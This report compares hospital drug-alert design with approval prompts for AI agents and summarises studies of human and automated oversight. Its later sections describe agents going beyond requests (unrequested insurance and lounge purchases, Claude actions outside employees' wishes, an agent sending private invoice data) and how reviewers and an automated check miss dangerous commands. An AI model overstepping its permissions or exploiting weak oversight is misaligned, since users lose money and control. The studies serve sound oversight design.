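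The time required was modest. The organisers spent about 120 hours preparing the programme, and volunteers spent from 2 to more than 20 hours. Leuven's pharmacists needed the equivalent of one half-time post for a daily service that reviewed overrides along with other prescribing problems. Their reviews reveal faulty rules and also protect individual patients, because a pharmacist can still contact the doctor after a bad override.

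### Filtering alerts with patient data and AI

A hospital can hide an alert only for patients who are unlikely to benefit from it, instead of removing it for everyone. According to the review *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*, a children's hospital in Tennessee suppressed some interruptive interaction alerts and used patients' records to filter others, reducing the total by 40%.

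Allergy alerts seem well suited to this approach. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, where clinicians overrode 98.9%. Only 9.7% of the alerts involved the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and the rest involved a related drug. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before. The researchers suggest that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts, assuming these patients tolerated the drug.

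The lower figure is much easier to defend. In 52% of all alerts, the patient had received the drug after someone recorded the allergy, which suggests that a clinician had already considered the risk. In the other 18%, the patient had received it only before the allergy appeared in the record, so that earlier dose might have caused the reaction. Even a later dose does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug, because the study did not check how patients reacted to it.

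Clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of the patient receiving it. They hardly seemed to distinguish between the two groups, though they may have had other good reasons to override. In contrast, the clinicians at Sanford Health who ordered painkillers accepted nearly all alerts for patients with no earlier prescription.

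The Birmingham study applied a simple rule to past records. Nobody hid alerts from clinicians, so the study cannot show whether patients would have been safe with fewer alerts or whether clinicians would have read the remaining ones more carefully.

A machine-learning filter could combine many more details, such as test results, earlier doses and the doctor's specialty, to predict which alerts matter. It could be trained on past overrides, which are plentiful, but it would then learn clinicians' mistakes too. In Birmingham, clinicians overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts, so a model that hid every one would match their decisions equally often. Judgments from chart reviews would be better training data, but they take far longer to collect and depend on the reviewers' criteria.

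Researchers have also tried using language models to help maintain alerts. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023) tested ChatGPT's suggestions for improving seven alerts that Vanderbilt's staff had already reviewed for Clickbusters. *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) used a language model to summarise the comments clinicians left when overriding alerts. Using AI to review existing alerts and comments is less risky than testing a filter on patients, because a person can reject a bad suggestion before it affects care.

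A hospital could first test a filter by showing every alert as usual and recording which ones the filter would have hidden. Pharmacists could then check those cases for real hazards. If the results were good, a randomized trial could test whether hiding the alerts helps clinicians notice the others without harming patients.

A hospital would have to keep checking alerts after hiding them, because hidden alerts produce no overrides or comments to review. It could keep logging them and ask pharmacists to examine a random sample each month. A shopping service that stopped asking about repeat purchases would need a similar check, since the customer may have returned the item last time.

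## How forcefully to interrupt

After choosing which alerts to keep, a hospital has to decide how much each one should interrupt the doctor. It can use a passive notice, a pop-up that closes with one click, one that requires a reason, one that requires a password, or a hard stop. Each step makes the warning harder to ignore but takes more time, even from doctors who have read it and have a good reason to continue.

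*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles to find out which designs lead prescribers to change an order. Prescribers accepted an average of 38.7% of the advice in 15 studies of pop-ups, compared with 61.6% in seven studies of other designs (p = 0.026).

None of those seven studies tested a passive notice on the prescriber's screen. Four sent the alerts to pharmacists, two sent them to prescribers by fax or mail, and one left it to the prescriber to start the check. A hospital therefore can't use the comparison to decide whether to replace its pop-ups with notices.

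Many of the pop-ups had extra features, such as sorting by severity, a button for a common correction like a lower dose, or a required reason for an override. None of these features appeared to raise acceptance. The only change that appeared to raise it was sending alerts to pharmacists, and the evidence for that is four studies and a visual comparison of the results. Those alerts covered areas such as antibiotic choice and doses for patients with poor kidney function, so their subject may explain part of the difference.

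The review also shows that acceptance rates depend heavily on what researchers count. In three studies, they first counted only the changes that prescribers made inside the pop-up, then added changes made after closing it. The broader count raised acceptance from 26% to 41% in one study, 40% to 66% in another, and 18% to 47% in the third. Some prescribers may have planned those later changes anyway. Hussain and colleagues used the broader count to compare designs, but they did not count monitoring as acceptance. A doctor who keeps a patient on warfarin, adds the antibiotic and books an INR test would count as having rejected the advice.

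### Passive notices and simple pop-ups

A passive notice requires no action and takes almost no time, but the doctor may never see it. A simple pop-up interrupts the doctor and requires a click. It fails when doctors click automatically, as clinicians may have done with many of the Duke alerts they closed in under three seconds.

There is little evidence that interruptive alerts (pop-ups) work better than passive ones (notices). *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that prescribing improved in all four studies of passive alerts, and in 38 of 43 non-randomized studies and 8 of 12 randomized trials of interruptive alerts. But only four studies tested passive alerts, none of them was randomized, and hospitals presumably use passive alerts for different problems than interruptive ones.

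*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared a commercial system's passive alert with one that required a response. Both warned hospital clinicians about combining warfarin with NSAIDs, a group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen and can cause bleeding. The alert that required a response did no better at reducing the combination. Clinicians can respond to a pop-up without giving it any more thought than they would give a passive notice.

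Passive notices can also fail almost completely, as they did in the Seoul emergency department. But Park and colleagues sampled alerts that doctors often overrode and had no comparison group, so their result is closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

### Sorting pop-ups by severity

Tiering lets a hospital use several forms of alert at once. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts over a year at two academic hospitals that used the same service to check for interactions. One hospital used hard stops for the most severe interactions and displayed each lower level differently, while the other did not vary its alerts by severity.

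| Share of alerts that clinicians accepted | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

Clinicians had no way to continue with both drugs, so the 100% acceptance rate doesn't show that the alerts persuaded them. The moderate alerts are more informative, because clinicians could override them at both hospitals and accepted nearly three times as many at the tiered one. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide, suggests that clinicians there had less alert fatigue because they saw fewer interruptive alerts. But the study compared only two hospitals, and other differences between their clinicians or patients could have contributed.

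Brigham and Women's Hospital later stopped varying how forcefully its alerts interrupted, when its outpatient clinics changed software in 2015. The old system used hard stops, required reasons and passive notices. The new one used a pop-up at every level, differing only in colour, icon and label. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compares the clinics before and after the change.

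Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and acceptance fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. The new system warned about many interactions that were less important, but acceptance also fell for the same drug pairs. For the antidepressant citalopram with the stomach drug omeprazole, a middle-level pair in both systems, alerts rose from 716 to 1,773 in six months, while the number clinicians accepted fell from 212 to 158.

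In March 2016, the hospital hid the lowest level of alerts, which halved the number of interruptive interaction alerts. Acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe level and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle one. Wright and colleagues conclude that the form of the alerts, especially the loss of tiering, probably mattered more than their number.

That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Even after the change, clinicians saw almost three times as many interruptive alerts as in the old system, and they may not have regained their trust in the alerts. Wright and colleagues also rely on Paterno's results, which they describe as a change within one system after it added tiers. Paterno's study actually compared two hospitals over the same year, so it is weaker support than they suggest. The new system's alerts also appeared later, which may have mattered because a doctor who is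 ready to sign has already put work into the order.

Brigham's new system let clinicians override alerts for five of the most common drug pairs that the old system had blocked with hard stops. Clinicians cancelled a drug after only 28 of these 173 alerts (16%). The study did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate, so clinicians may have been prescribing dangerous combinations, the old system may have been blocking some that were acceptable with care, or both.

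### Asking for a reason

Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert adds a menu choice or some typing. Supporters hope that having to justify an override will make doctors think again, and the recorded reasons may help the hospital improve the alert. *CDIX program makes alerts more meaningful* reports that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, recommends requiring a typed response to the more significant alerts.

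Doctors can satisfy the requirement without thinking, though, as some in Riyadh did by entering meaningless strings. They can also give a good reason but not act on it, like the Boston doctors who promised to monitor a patient but did not order the test in time.

Doctors' reasons for overriding an alert look more sincere in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The study examined a pop-up about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease at 15 primary care clinics. To close it, doctors had to accept its advice, give a reason for overriding it, or ask for a reminder at the next visit. They overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts, most often saying that they planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Samal and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors had read the advice. But the study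 did not check whether doctors followed through, so some may have just picked a respectable answer from the list.

The alert still seems to have influenced treatment. Patients received care in line with its advice in 49.9% of cases when their doctors saw the alert and in 34.6% when the system only logged it. Blood pressure also improved more in the patients whose doctors saw it. Doctors often acted outside the pop-up, so a hospital that looked only at the override rate might have removed a useful alert.

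The alert was badly timed because it appeared when the doctor opened the chart. One doctor used the comment box to demand, in capital letters, an end to an alert that blocked the start of a visit. The alert also came with a drug order already selected. At least four patients later reported prescriptions that their doctors had apparently signed by mistake. One of them found a blood pressure drug they had never taken on their medication list.

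### Asking for a password

A password requirement can be a small nuisance or a serious obstacle, depending on where the password comes from. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan. To override an alert, doctors there had to call a pharmacist for a password that changed every day, then select a reason.

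Doctors still overrode 111 of 170 alerts (65.3%). The paper argues that they must have known about the danger because they had spoken to a pharmacist. But the system recorded only that the pharmacist had issued a password, and some pharmacists may have read out the code without explaining the interaction. Nearly all the doctors chose "others" as their reason, so even having to get a password from a pharmacist did not produce a useful explanation.

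Many of the overrides may have been sound. The most common pair, with 35 overrides, was a statin with a fibrate. Both drugs improve blood fat levels, and together they can damage muscle, but doctors sometimes combine them deliberately. Patients' records showed no injuries from the overridden combinations up to 28 months later, though with 111 overrides, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3%.

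The study had no comparison group without passwords, so it is unclear how many of the 59 cancelled orders resulted from the extra effort. That effort also accumulates, since 361 alerts, excluding same-day repeats, concerned a drug pair that the same doctor had already dealt with for the same patient. The paper suggests switching off the alert for that doctor, patient and drug pair after an override. This would save many phone calls, but the doctor would get no warning if the patient's kidneys failed six months later.

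### A hard stop in Philadelphia

The trial that ended early because of treatment delays, at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, tested an alert for warfarin prescribed with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the pair in the opening example. The old system at Brigham and Women's required clinicians only to give a reason for this combination, so leading hospitals had chosen different types of alert for the same danger.

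*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the alert blocked orders for warfarin or the antibiotic when the patient was already taking the other. The alert's text prohibited the combination except when the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get a warfarin order through by stopping the antibiotic. To add the antibiotic, they had to call the pharmacy or enter that it was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that affects people with weak immune systems. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

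Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls the design a "nearly hard stop" because a clinician could bypass it by a deliberately inconvenient method. The trial ran from 9 August 2006 to 13 February 2007. It randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them doctors in training, to the new alert or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them about the interaction. For the control group, the researchers identified the orders that would have triggered the alert.

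| | Nearly hard stop | Pharmacist's call |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have caused one | 194 | 148 |
| Patients | 52 | 44 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Clinician reordered the drug within 10 minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the new alert (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians as 88% less likely to reorder, which overstates the change because the share who reordered fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%.

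Ten minutes is also a short time, so some clinicians may have returned to the order later, as many doctors in Seoul did, and some of the pharmacists' calls may have come too late to count. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although a difference between the groups remained at the end. Even an alert that blocks the order can apparently become less effective as clinicians get used to it.

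Every month, the researchers looked for delays that the alert had probably or definitely caused. They found four:

- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
- A critically ill patient did not get the antibiotic to prevent an infection.
- One patient's warfarin was a day late.
- Another patient's warfarin was three days late.

The records showed no infection or blood clot resulting from these delays. But the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial about a month early. The same board had at first objected to the trial because it was so sure the alert would work that it thought it unethical to leave the control group without it.

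Four of 52 patients is about 8%, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The alert may also have prevented some bleeding, but nobody knows how much. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out whether the benefit outweighed the harm. The trial also looked only for delays caused by the new alert, so it didn't count delays in the control group for comparison.

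The failures show why blocking an order is hard. The rule detected the two drugs, but a patient might need both, and the exceptions worked only if a busy clinician noticed them and followed through. The two hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason.

Hard stops have done better elsewhere. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* summarises a Yale review of 32 articles, four of which compared hard stops with alerts that users could override by entering a reason. Hard stops worked better in three, and the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None of the studies compared how many patients each type of alert harmed, and patient harm was the issue that ended the Philadelphia trial.

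The Yale review also found users working around hard stops. At one hospital, clinicians avoided a note template because it would not let them continue without stating the purpose of chemotherapy. In another study, researchers suspected users of entering false data to stay below the alert threshold. A false entry may be worse than an override, because the next clinician could rely on it.

Strom told HCPLive, in *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", only when there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A hard alert suits that case because delaying acne treatment by a few days does little harm, but it is a poor fit for warfarin and the antibiotic because a patient may urgently need either drug.

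### Sending the alert to a pharmacist

A hospital can also change who receives the alert. If a pharmacist gets it first, the doctor hears only about problems the pharmacist thinks are worth a call. Hussain and colleagues offer three reasons why doctors might accept more advice this way: a colleague can word it more politely than a pop-up, doctors already rely on pharmacists for it, and pharmacists filter out irrelevant warnings.

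*The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* includes three randomized trials of alerts to pharmacists, all in American health plans that run their own clinics and pharmacies. In one, the alerts covered drugs that can be dangerous for patients with poor kidney function. Patients received 33% of these drugs in error or at the wrong dose with the alerts, compared with 49% without them. In another, 2.9% of pregnant women received a drug that could harm the fetus, compared with 5.5% in the control group. The difference was smaller in the third trial, which covered drugs that are often unsuitable for people over 65 (1.8% against 2.2%).

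These results are good evidence that alerting pharmacists works better than not alerting them. They don't show that pharmacists respond better than doctors, because none of the trials sent the same alerts to doctors. The alerts were also forceful; in the pregnancy and age trials, the system would not print a prescription label until the pharmacist had dealt with the problem.

Sending an alert to a pharmacist does not make it more accurate. The pregnancy trial ended early because the system misidentified some drugs. In the kidney trial, 32% of the alerts were false at first, and the share fell to 0.5% a year after the team set a separate threshold for each drug. Pharmacists, like the one at UCSF who dismissed the overdose warning, can also tire of alerts, so a hospital that sends every weak alert to the pharmacy may only move the fatigue there.

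### Letting the doctor answer later

A doctor may agree with an alert but have no time to act on it. In Samal's study, doctors chose "remind me next visit" for 182 of the 1,243 alerts (14.6%). They postponed 18 of those 182 again at the next visit, and some doctors did so repeatedly.

Deferring the alert may have been sensible if the patient had come in with something more urgent. But clinicians had to give a reason to override the alert and not to defer it, so deferring was also the easiest way to close the window. Samal and colleagues consider both explanations possible. A hospital could tell them apart more easily if it also required a reason for deferrals, or limited their number.

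Deferring an alert works for problems that develop over months, such as high blood pressure. It does not work for an antibiotic that the patient will take tonight unless the order is also held, which makes the alert a hard stop with the same risk of delay.

### The same forms for a purchase

Suppose a shopping agent has chosen a $220 office chair. The company that runs the agent could use any of these forms, depending on the kind of purchase:

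| Form | What the shopper has to do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Nothing. The agent buys the chair and sends a receipt with a cancel button | The shopper opens the receipt after the chair has shipped |
| Confirmation | Check the chair, seller, total and return terms, then tap "Buy" | The shopper taps out of habit |
| Typed reason | Type why the purchase should go ahead | The shopper types "ok" |
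| Re-authentication | Use a fingerprint, passkey or password | The shopper proves who they are without reading the order |
| Refusal | Buy the chair without the agent | An urgent purchase is late, or the shopper buys the same wrong chair elsewhere |

A receipt takes the least effort, but it comes after the money has left the account, so its usefulness depends on whether the shopper can still cancel or return the item. A confirmation comes in time to prevent a mistaken purchase, but the NSAID trial suggests that requiring a response may not be enough to make someone consider the warning.

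Judging by the reasons clinicians type when they override alerts, shoppers probably won't type useful ones either. A shopper might type "I need a chair," which would be true even if the agent had picked the wrong one. Asking for the detail most likely to be wrong, such as the width of the space where the chair has to fit, might work better. The agent could then check that width against the product page. A shopper in a hurry might guess, so a company should test this before relying on it.

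Re-authentication resembles the Hokkaido password, but that password was demanding because it required a call to a pharmacist, whereas a fingerprint takes a second and involves nobody else. A fingerprint can stop a thief, or a child with a parent's phone, from approving the chair purchase. It does much less for an owner who has stopped reading the prompts, and since AP2 already allows a fingerprint as ordinary consent to a cart, the gesture may become as automatic as a tap.

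The closest equivalent to the pharmacist is a second person who knows something the shopper may not, such as an office manager who knows the company already has six spare chairs. The manager would need to receive few enough requests to have time to read them. A "decide tonight" button would help a busy person, provided the agent holds the order and warns that the price or stock may change.

Anthropic's ban on purchases in Chrome was a refusal in this sense, because even the user's approval could not lift it. A company that wants a less strict block could copy the Philadelphia alert and let the shopper complete the purchase through a slower process. The company should then count both the mistakes this prevents and the people who give up on something they need, such as a replacement for a broken wheelchair part.

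## What people do when AI agents ask for approval

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems already in use ask permission for some of their actions. Much of the evidence on how people answer these requests comes from programming, where an agent may ask dozens of times a day.

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code covers prompts about single actions, such as running a command. When the agent proposes a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, according to data that Anthropic published in August 2026. This shows that Claude Code users are willing to reject what the agent proposes, but it doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. A plan contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean asking for a revision.

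Many users also avoid the prompts. In the same data, 62% had at some point bypassed them or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that users had left on. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

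Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The rise since then doesn't by itself show that users became less careful, but a test that plants requests they should reject can measure how many they catch.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated check, which uses a language model.

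| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated check caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the 937 the automated check caught alone.

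Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code users reject about 3% of all prompts, so by then the testers were doing little better than someone rejecting prompts at random at that rate.

This decline looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Anthropic does not report whether it randomised when the command appeared. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, their habits could explain part of the drop.

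The test may also exaggerate how careless people are in ordinary work. The testers were not using their own code and could reasonably assume that nothing in a paid study would do real damage. Judging a command also takes more technical knowledge than recognising the wrong shoe size, which most shoppers can do. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article explaining why it was making the automated check the default.

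The check did somewhat worse on real cases. An earlier version missed about nine (17%) of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A check on a shopping agent could similarly misjudge whether "sort out my trip" covers travel insurance. Anthropic says its check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

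Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A language model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

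### What programmers say about their own approvals

Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the seeded test suggests. In an October 2026 study, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers:

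| What respondents said about permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| They read them carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve them by default | 20.6% |
| They look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| They look more closely at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |

These answers suggest that people try to save their attention for risky requests. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a series of similar requests. Others blamed deadlines, or said they relaxed when the agent worked in an isolated environment where it could do little harm.

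Anthropic's testers mostly failed to notice clearly dangerous commands, which weakens the case for skimming routine requests. Salerno and colleagues relied on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people may not know how often they miss something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants described continuing to prompt an AI and approve its actions without necessarily thinking about the content.

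Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may come from tiredness or a deadline. A shopping agent that stopped asking about a seller after ten approvals could be treating ten careless taps as lasting permission. It would be safer for the agent to ask the shopper whether to stop asking.

Records of code reviews show a similar change over time, and they are ambiguous in the same way as override rates. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments became fewer and shorter. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not just become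 more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who merely trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code is good. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have improved, and they had no direct measure of code quality. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but no matching decline in the language of their comments.

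### Unrequested purchases on a simulated trip

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval prompts on people closer to the likely users of a shopping agent. The participants, 113 US residents who did not work in software, supervised a simulated assistant for one day of email, errands and travel in August 2026. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, including two unrequested purchases: $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

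Yan compared three permission designs:

- **Every action:** the participant approved or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a language model let eight actions through and asked the participant about the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Personal rules:** the participant first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

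| | Every action | Automated review | Personal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Approved the $12 insurance when asked | 12 of 34 (35.3%) | 22 of 44 (50.0%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |
| Approved the $25 lounge pass when asked | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 17 of 44 (38.6%) | 19 of 31 (61.3%) |

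People who wrote their own rules were the least protected. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants reported a high sense of control in all three designs, so this feeling was a poor indicator of how well they were protected.

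Participants postponed most decisions when they set their rules, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. In this group, 148 cases of overreach went ahead, 133 after a person approved them and only 15 automatically.

For spending, 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask", perhaps because the alternatives were so crude. "Never" would have blocked the airport ride they needed, and "allow" would have let the assistant buy the lounge pass. A narrower rule, such as permission to spend up to $40 on a ride to the airport, would have allowed the ride and blocked the pass. But crude alternatives can't fully explain the preference for "ask", because 23 of the 35 also chose it for private information. All the attempts to read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked nothing participants needed, although they did not know this when they wrote the rule.

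The approval rates for the two purchases leave out the four participants with a different spending rule, which could make the rules group look more permissive than it was. Even if all four had blocked both purchases, 19 of 35 people (54%) would still have bought each one. That is well above the other groups' rates for the lounge pass, but barely above the 50% approval rate for the insurance under automated review.

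Assignment was also only partly random. Yan randomly assigned the first participants to the three designs, then recruited more people only for the rules group. Among the 94 randomly assigned participants, the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than people who approved every action, so the later recruits did not create the gap. But only 16 of the 94 were in the rules group, fewer than an even random split would usually produce. If more people abandoned that version before finishing, those who stayed may have differed from people in the other groups.

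Approving overreach was not necessarily a mistake. Yan defined overreach by the assigned tasks, and someone might be glad to have travel insurance once the assistant suggests it. Before the simulation, participants answered questions about similar actions. The rules group later approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said the assistant should never take. They may have changed their minds on seeing a specific offer, or they may have agreed without much thought. Nobody paid for anything, so people might be stricter with their own money.

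### Whether fewer prompts bring closer scrutiny

Experience in medicine suggests that people will pay more attention to each warning if they see fewer, more relevant ones. The best test of this in Yan's study is the comparison between automated review and approving every action, because participants were randomly assigned to these groups and all of them saw all seven cases of overreach. Automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and raised their positive predictive value from 39% to 70%, if we count overreach as the problem.

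People did not become stricter with automated review. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach with it and 59.6% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8. But automated review had removed many of the easiest decisions, so the longer average does not show that they read any given prompt more carefully.

Anthropic's data seem to conflict with Yan's finding, since testers caught fewer dangerous commands after more prompts. Both findings can be true if attention fades only after dozens of prompts. Yan's participants answered at most 18 and spent a couple of minutes on them, so they would not yet have lost much attention, and cutting the number to 10 would not help them.

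Problems were also much more common in Yan's study. People who approved every action saw seven cases of overreach in 18 prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. People may stay alert when they often find something wrong. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, describes a browser game in which about 34% of an agent's commands were threats. The average player caught about two-thirds of them, far more than Anthropic's testers did. But players knew their job was to find threats, so the game shows how well people can spot threats when they expect them.

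The studies also measured different kinds of decisions. Hardly anyone wants to run a dangerous command, so approving one suggests that the person did not read or understand it. A shopper can read an offer of $12 insurance carefully and still accept it, so closer attention would not necessarily lower the approval rate for such offers.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) used a simulation to show how asking for approval less often could make an agent safer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a limit, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. With a limit of 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the agent asked about all 125 actions, compared with 42% when it asked about only the riskiest 64% of actions.

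This result depends on the assumed decline, as Turan acknowledges, and the simulated reviewer starts out perfect. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. For people like them, fewer prompts would help only modestly:

Share of mistakes caught = share of mistakes that trigger a prompt × share of those that the person notices

Suppose a shopping agent asks for approval of every purchase, and a tired shopper notices 5% of the agent's mistakes. The agent then starts asking only about the riskiest fifth of purchases, which contain 80% of the mistakes. If the shopper now notices 17% of the mistakes in that fifth, they catch about 14% of all mistakes (0.80 × 0.17), nearly three times as many as before. The shopper still misses the other 86%.

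The benefit could be larger over months than within one session, because someone who has used an agent for a year may already be inattentive at the first prompt of the day. Neither Yan nor Anthropic measured this.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A shopping company could separate the effect of fewer prompts from the effect of more relevant ones by randomly assigning customers to three groups for several months:

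| Group | When the agent asks for confirmation |
|---|---|
| All | For every purchase |
| Random fifth | For one purchase in five, chosen at random |
| Riskiest fifth | For the one purchase in five that an automated check rates as riskiest |

Comparing the "all" and "random fifth" groups would show the effect of the number of prompts alone, because the same share of prompts would contain mistakes in both groups. Comparing the two groups that see fewer prompts would show the effect of relevance, because both would see the same number. Baysari and colleagues varied number and relevance separately in their hospital simulation, but it lasted a single sitting, so it can't show what happens over months.

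At the end, the company would plant the same mistake, such as two pairs of shoes instead of one, in one prompt for each customer. If the customer approved the order, the company would cancel it. The mistake should be something the customer clearly doesn't want, unlike travel insurance, which some customers might want. New customers would take the same test as a baseline.

With about 100 people per group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 17% and 5%. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 17% and 12%, it would need nearly 800 per group. It could also measure how long people spend on each prompt. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that attention may be fading if review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but review times are as ambiguous as alert dwell times.

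The company would also have to count mistakes in purchases made without a prompt. Customers in the "random fifth" group could be twice as likely to notice a mistake in a prompt and still catch fewer mistakes overall, because the agent would make four out of five purchases without asking.

### Showing people the consequence

Someone who reads an approval prompt carefully can still make a bad decision if the prompt leaves out information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found that users often can't tell from a command what it will do to their files.

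*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) tested prompts that explain the consequence of an action. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, but an ordinary prompt doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows, which the user wanted to keep private.

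The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four types of prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
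| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same information, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

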